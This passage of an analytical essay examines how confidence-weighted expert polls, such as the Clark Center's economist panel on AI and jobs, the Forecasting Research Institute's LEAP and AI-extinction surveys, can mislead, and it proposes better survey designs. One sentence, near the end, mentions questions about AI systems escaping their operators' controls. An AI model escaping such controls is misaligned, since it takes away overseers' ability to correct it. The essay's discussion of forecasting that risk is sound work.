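The last figure comes from a few extremely large misses, which shows that how one combines the answers can matter far more than the weights. The other two figures also call for some caution. Cooke points out that experts' percentage errors have such extreme outliers that their average does not stabilize as the data accumulate, so the gap between 3.8 and 2.2 may depend on a handful of questions.

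Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) raises a more basic objection, that weights chosen to fit the test questions will look good on those same questions. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. A result at least that strong would happen about one time in five if the methods were equally good.

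Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights. An expert who did terribly on a question has a better record than she should once it is removed, so she gets extra weight on the question she got wrong. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore used 80 percent of each study's questions to set the weights and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This is good evidence for the method, though the score was Cooke's own product of calibration and information. On the new questions, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and they scored higher because they were much more precise.

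Few of these comparisons include self-rated weights. Rowe and Wright describe one study that allows a comparison, by Larréché and Moinpour (1983). A group's estimates improved when the researchers averaged only the members whom an outside measure identified as most expert, but not when they chose members by confidence.

The economics panel would have trouble finding fourteen test questions for Cooke's method, because predicting official statistics doesn't show how well an economist judges the effects of a tariff.

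### Letting people skip questions

Declining to answer is the closest thing in this research to an "uncertain" vote. In *Making a wiser crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) let some people choose which questions to answer and assigned questions to others. The crowds of people who chose their questions were more accurate. People evidently had some idea of what they knew, and the crowds could benefit from it without anyone comparing one person's confidence rating with another's.

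In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) studied how generally confidence weighting makes group answers more accurate. Participants worked on a range of problems that people often get wrong, then took part in betting markets, auctions or committees, where those who felt surer could have more influence on the result. This greatly reduced the group's errors in some tasks, but made no difference or increased them in others. Much of the variation came from whether the people who got a problem right were more confident than those who got it wrong. On some problems, both were equally confident.

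If panelists used "uncertain" the way these volunteers used skipping, it would be best to leave those votes out and look only at the economists who took a side. That would be a mistake for Samuelson's votes on effects that pull in opposite directions, or for anyone else who has studied a question and found it open, because we learn something about the question from those votes, whereas we learn only about the volunteer from a skipped trivia question.

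### When weighting helps

Confidence weighting is most likely to make group answers more accurate when the group is small, its members have different information, most people would get the question right, and the ratings have been adjusted for differences in how people use the scale. It fails on questions that mislead nearly everyone, and when one member is much less able than the others but just as confident. The panel is a mixed fit at best, because it is large, its members have read much the same research, and the center does not adjust for people who habitually give high or low ratings.

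A panel's size limits how much confidence weighting can help. Suppose 40 economists vote independently on a statement that is either true or false. Half rate their confidence 8 and are right 70 percent of the time, and the other half rate it 4 and are right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote will be right about 97.7 percent of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote about 98.4 percent. If the ratings are instead unrelated to accuracy and everyone is right 65 percent of the time, the majority will still be right about 97.7 percent of the time, but the weighted vote only about 97.0 percent. Weighting could therefore raise or lower accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. Real economists' errors are not independent, which makes the majority less reliable than in this example, but weighting can't remove an error they all share.

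None of these experiments tested whether confidence in an "uncertain" answer helps make a group's answer more accurate. The RAND students and the people in Rothschild's study estimated numbers, and tournament forecasters gave probabilities. Bahrami's and Koriat's participants had to choose one of two answers, and Koriat's confidence scale began at 50 percent, for a pure guess. On that scale, being uncertain meant having low confidence, so nobody could have given Hoxby's answer.

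## Reading confidence in surveys of AI experts

In May 2026 the economics panel voted on whether AI use over the next ten years will substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries. With votes weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds answered "uncertain", 9 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed and 2 percent strongly disagreed, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*.

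More of the economists took a side on two related statements in the same poll. On whether AI will hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, 4 percent strongly agreed, 47 percent agreed, 36 percent were uncertain and 13 percent disagreed. On whether AI will make the returns to education substantially more uncertain, 9 percent strongly agreed and 60 percent agreed.

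The Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, apparently from late 2025, reports a poll of economists on whether AI will substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. In Europe the figures were 44, 50 and 6 percent. On each of three earlier statements about regulating AI, the US panel's median vote was "uncertain" and its median confidence was 5.

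### What the comments show

Some of the comments on unemployment are what most people would expect from an uncertain economist. In the Clark Center's record of the May poll, Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that it is "too early to know", since past technologies haven't raised unemployment but this one could. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected many jobs to disappear and said we don't yet know how many new ones will appear.

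Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth wrote "low conviction, but it does not seem to be happening", and added that some forces push each way. This comment would fit "disagree" with a confidence of 2 about as well as "uncertain" with a 2. If he was fairly sure about the opposing forces, it would also fit "uncertain" with a 7.

Ivan Werning of MIT called the loss of earnings for high-skilled workers a "real possibility" and a reasonable guess, but said he had low confidence in his "guesstimate" because uncertainty remained high. He said much the same about the returns to education. So he gives his best guess in the vote and expresses his doubt in the confidence rating, while other panelists express doubt by voting "uncertain". Suppose two economists both think a statement is 60 percent likely to be true and feel they know little about it. One follows Werning's practice and votes "agree" with a confidence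 of 2. The other votes "uncertain" with a confidence of 5. The weighted chart then shows 71 percent "uncertain" and 29 percent "agree", although the two hold the same opinion.

In a Clark Center poll about companies that avoid the stock market, the economist Chad Syverson gave a confidence of 3 for two different answers. He answered "uncertain" on whether this hurts growth, and wrote that beyond one tentative idea "I just don't know". He answered "agree" on whether private firms' secrecy about their finances leads to a worse use of capital, and wrote that he would defer strongly to his accounting colleagues.

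People also read the statement about high-skilled workers in different ways. Robert Shimer agreed with it and commented that AI will hurt some high-skilled workers and help others. Larry Samuelson's comment was almost the same. Read literally, the statement is true if substantial numbers lose, however many gain, so Shimer's vote makes sense. But when the panel voted on the same statement in an earlier poll, Kashyap commented in the Clark Center's record that some would lose "for sure" and that the net effect was harder to judge. Someone who thinks the statement is about the net effect could reasonably answer "uncertain" while expecting exactly what Shimer expects.

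Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, is one of the few panelists to give a probability. He agreed that AI will substantially raise growth, and put the chance of at least half a point of extra productivity growth at more than 0.5. Werning wrote on the Clark Center's *Ivan Werning* page that the effects on growth will be positive but that whether they will be substantial is "highly uncertain and debatable". Blanchard's and Werning's forecasts might be nearly identical. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD, a business school in France, thought growth would probably be higher but not by much, and noted in the Clark Center's record that the word "substantial" is key.

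The vote on unemployment had a different problem. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so a worker who loses her job to AI and gives up looking doesn't raise it. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote that technologies that displace labor have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock also thought lower participation more likely, "but who knows". Richard Schmalensee of MIT mentioned underemployment, and Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. These economists could be quite unsure about the unemployment rate and still expect AI to do a lot of damage to workers.

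### What the weighted two-thirds tells us

The panel had 45 members in May, and four of them didn't answer. Suppose none of the other 41 chose "no opinion" and the confidence-weighted "uncertain" share was 66 percent. If everyone was equally confident, about 27 of the 41 answered "uncertain". If the uncertain economists averaged 4 and the rest averaged 5, which is closer to the usual pattern, about 29 did. If the uncertain economists were unusually confident, averaging 6 against 4 for the rest, about 23 did.

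These are the plausible cases. The formula alone allows anything from about 7 uncertain economists, if they all rated their confidence 10 and the others rated theirs 1, to about 37. So the published percentage doesn't mean that two-thirds of the economists were uncertain, though it is easily read that way. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), an edited reprint of the center's column, says that almost two-thirds of respondents "expressed uncertainty", weighted by confidence. Later, it gives the weighted shares for the earnings question simply as the shares of the panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

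The poll shows that few of these economists were willing to predict a substantial rise in unemployment with any confidence. If the 41 ratings averaged 5, they add up to 205, and 9 percent of that is about 18 points. Those points could come from four economists giving 4s and 5s or from two giving 9s.

The "uncertain" answers don't show that the panel thinks the chance is about one half. An economist who puts it at 20 percent may well answer "uncertain", especially if she isn't confident in that estimate. The answers also don't show that the economists agree with each other. Some of the 27 or so might think a rise fairly likely and others fairly unlikely, since none of them had to say which.

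### Asking for numbers instead

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts for probabilities and ranges. Its largest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It also includes about 1,400 members of the public.

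*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate survey about the economy that the institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey is the closest thing to a numerical version of the panel's AI polls, and the researchers invited every current and former member of the American panel.

| Survey | Who answered | What they gave |
|---|---|---|
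| Economics panel, May 2026 | 41 of 45 economists | A vote and a rating from 1 to 10 |
| LEAP, April and May 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Probabilities, and years by which something is 25, 50 and 75 percent likely |
| Karger and colleagues | 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | Values with a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being too high, and medians for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress |

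Neither project uses self-ratings to decide who is an expert. According to the *Appendix* to the economics survey, economists needed a doctorate and a job as an economist, and most also needed at least 300 citations or a position at a top-100 institution. Superforecasters qualified through their past accuracy. Participants express doubt by giving wider forecasts.

This lets researchers separate experts' doubt about their own forecasts from their disagreement with each other, two things the panel's "uncertain" share mixes together. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2 percent and another expects 4 percent, each with a standard deviation of one point. The average variance within the forecasts is 1, and the variance between the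 two central forecasts is also 1, so each makes up half of the total.

Now suppose both economists expect 3 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1.41. The total variance is still 2, but all of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty. We then ask both pairs whether growth will be above 3 percent. If their forecasts are normal distributions, the first pair would give probabilities of 16 and 84 percent and would probably vote "disagree" and "agree". The second pair would both say 50 percent and vote "uncertain". The average probability is 50 percent for both pairs.

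The economics survey also supports the comments about the unemployment rate. It asked people to suppose that AI progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent CEO. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050 in that case. AI would cause about half of the fall, equal to 10 million jobs. Yet the forecast for unemployment was only 6 percent, lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. An economist who believed these forecasts could fairly answer "uncertain", or even "disagree", to the panel's statement on unemployment.

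On growth, a survey's choice of word may affect experts' answers more than their forecasts do. The median respondent in each group expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, according to the Chicago Fed's page for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared with about 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. The gap is half a point. Blanchard gave the same amount to explain why he agreed that the increase would be substantial, but Fatás might well have disagreed given the same figure.

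Numerical answers can also be easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a LEAP survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts were to assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave an even chance of it happening by 2050. A person with exactly these views gives it a 40 percent chance by 2050 without the assumption. Similarly, the chance by 2039 is 25 percent with the assumption and 20 percent without it.

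The institute had to correct a similar confusion in 2025. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the report presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" thinks "rapid" has almost no chance of being the most popular answer. A forecaster who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will choose "rapid" would give the same number. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. At least one question in the later economics survey asks directly for the probability that a scenario will be the most common choice.

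A probability question therefore needs as much care with wording as a vote. But people can find mistakes in how a probability is reported, because it has a definite meaning to check the wording against. A confidence rating of 7 has no such meaning, so nobody could show in the same way that the Clark Center had misreported it.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Surveys about AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity have the same problems, and their numbers vary a lot more. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran the best-known one, surveying 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different group, chosen at random, was asked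 more narrowly about the same outcome happening because humans can't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent.

The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The extra detail probably made the outcome easier to imagine, a common effect, and the researchers held their estimates loosely enough for it to double the median. An expert with a lot of evidence would presumably be swayed less. But the survey collected only single percentages, so nobody can tell which researchers reached 5 percent after years of thought and which picked a small round number.

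An economist who says "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know" ends up in the middle on the panel's statements, but on a question where the median is 5 percent, the same person looks like one of the most worried people in the survey. Suppose 90 researchers say 5 percent and ten say 50 percent because they have no idea. The median is still 5 percent, but the mean is 9.5 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the broader question was about 16 percent, roughly three times the median. Many of the high answers must be sincere, since some researchers are very worried, but the survey can't distinguish them from answers that mean "I don't know."

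Missing answers can bias the results in either direction, and it is hard to know which. If people who feel ignorant skip the question, those who answer it have thought about it more. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Karger and colleagues reweighted their responses to adjust for nonresponse, which helps only if the people who replied have similar opinions about AI to those in the same field and career stage who didn't.

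Respondents to the economics survey were asked to account for extinction by entering −100 percent for any part of their growth forecast where human economic activity had ceased. One superforecaster entered −100 as the 10th percentile for 2050, explaining that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by then and that extinction was 40 percent likely if it did. One economist gave the same 10th percentile because of "at least a 10% risk" of catastrophe, and said −100 could also have been the 15th or 20th percentile.

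The researchers deserve credit for letting people record the possibility of extinction. But someone who puts extinction at 5 percent can't show it, because her 10th percentile falls in a world that still has an economy. The instructions for the unemployment rate told respondents to enter 0 percent if nobody was left to work or look for work. A forecaster who puts extinction above 10 percent would therefore give a 10th percentile of 0 percent unemployment, which looks optimistic unless one reads her written explanation. A separate question asking for the probability that the economy ceases to exist would avoid both problems.

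### Whether the people who know more worry more

Weighting answers by self-rated knowledge would raise a survey's headline estimate of risk if experts who rate their knowledge highly also gave higher estimates. Some evidence suggests they do. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines tended to give higher estimates than those who had thought little about them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

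Familiarity with the arguments might make people worry, but people also read the arguments because they are already worried. A researcher who finds the subject silly won't read about instrumental convergence, and her estimate of the risk would be low whether or not the arguments are any good. Giving extra weight to respondents who say they know the subject would therefore partly favor those who were already concerned.

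The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that weighting by past forecasting accuracy would do the opposite. In the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and experts made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert on AI put it at 3 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. People could therefore justify whichever number they wanted by choosing to trust either those with good track records or those who had studied AI.

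Some of these comparisons also relied on very small samples. One question in the tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The median probability that he would do so by 2050 was 20.5 percent among roughly 30 superforecasters and 46 percent among only five experts on the subject. If those five answers were weighted by confidence, the result would mostly reflect which experts tend to rate their own confidence highly.

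### Why outcomes can't check the weights

To know which weights are right, somebody has to compare the answers with what happened. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to do that. If humanity reaches 2100 in good shape, the evidence will favor the person who said 0.38 percent over the one who said 3 percent by a factor of only 1.03, because the first gave survival a probability of 0.9962 and the second gave it 0.97. Seventy years of waiting would therefore teach us almost nothing about whom to trust.

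Organizers sometimes replace the missing outcome with somebody's judgment. The tournament used Bostrom's, and LEAP's question about professional work depends on whether more than half of its own panelists agree that the criteria have been met. This makes a question scorable but slightly changes what forecasters are predicting. A panelist could be confident that AI will meet the definition by 2035 and still forecast 2045, because she expects her colleagues to take ten years to agree.

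The other substitute is a question that resolves soon. The organization METR measures how long a software task AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. LEAP asked panelists to forecast METR's results. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

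AI also advanced faster in mathematics than the experts expected. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to one of them that month. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and AI agents found the solution. An expert who said 60 percent gets a Brier score of 0.16, and one who said 90 percent gets 0.01.

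The institute checked the 2022 tournament in the same way once some of its questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025, so both groups were far off, the superforecasters more so. But across all the resolved questions, the institute found no clear link between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk. People with good short-run records disagreed about the long-run risk, so weighting forecasts by those records wouldn't have settled the question.

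Forecasting benchmark scores tests whether someone understands the pace of AI progress, but estimates of harm also depend on the effects of that progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. A benchmark test would therefore mostly distinguish between experts' views on the pace of progress, where they already roughly agree.

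Near-term questions about AI's effects would be more useful. The survey includes one about the labor force participation rate at the beginning of 2030, whose answer will be known within a few years. If the rate is still 62 percent, an economist who expected AI to push it below 60 will know that forecast was wrong. For AI risk, the equivalent might be questions about how often AI systems cause serious accidents or escape their operators' controls. The answers would show who is good at predicting smaller failures. But people disagree about whether smaller failures are a guide to an extinction-level one, and some of the most worried expect little warning.

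### Better questions and their costs

The economics panel could learn most by asking for a forecast with a range. Instead of voting on whether AI will "lead to" more unemployment, economists could forecast the unemployment rate in 2036 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The width of the range would show how certain each economist claims to be. But these forecasts wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because recessions and interest rates also affect unemployment. To estimate that effect, the center would have to ask for a second forecast that nobody could ever check, such as the unemployment rate if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

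Long questionnaires also get fewer responses. The panel got answers from 41 of its 45 members in May. Karger and colleagues invited more than 600 economists from one of their several pools alone, but only 69 took part across all the pools. If the center tripled the length of its polls, it might be left mainly with economists who like forecasting.

Experts who vote "uncertain" could give their reason with one more click: the evidence is balanced, there is little evidence, they haven't followed the research, the answer depends on something the statement leaves out, or the wording is unclear. In the May poll, Maskin would probably have chosen little evidence. José Scheinkman of Columbia would probably have said the answer depends on something left out, since he thought unemployment would rise in countries with rigid wages and wages would suffer elsewhere. Richard Thaler's whole comment on the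 education statement was "Could go either way!", which doesn't make clear which reason he would have picked.

The follow-up should also go to people who agree or disagree with a rating of 3 or less, or it would miss everyone who answers the way Werning does. Economists may not want to admit under their own names that they haven't read the literature, so the center would do better to publish only the totals. If 27 uncertain economists choose among five reasons, most reasons will get only a handful of votes. It would take many polls to say anything general, but the center runs many.

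The Clark Center has already asked a question that could serve as a test. In a February 2026 flash poll, it asked economists which of several ranges the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, then around $6.6 trillion, would fall into two years later. Forty-three answered, and anyone will be able to check their answers in February 2028. If the center collected a confidence rating with each answer of this kind, it could eventually check whether answers rated 8 are right more often than answers rated 4.

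That would take years, and one forecast every few months is a weak test. Famous people may also be reluctant to take part if the center publishes their scores. It could publish only the relationship between ratings and accuracy for the whole group, but then it would have no basis for individual weights.

The easiest change is to draw both charts from the same people. The center would calculate the unweighted shares among the economists who gave a rating, and state separately how many gave "no opinion" or didn't answer. Then any difference between the charts would come from the confidence ratings alone. This needs no new question, and the center could redo its old polls because it publishes every vote and rating. The only real drawback is that new unweighted charts wouldn't match the old ones until the center redid them. For the May poll, readers could see whether the "almost two-thirds" who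 were uncertain about AI and unemployment were 23 economists or 29.
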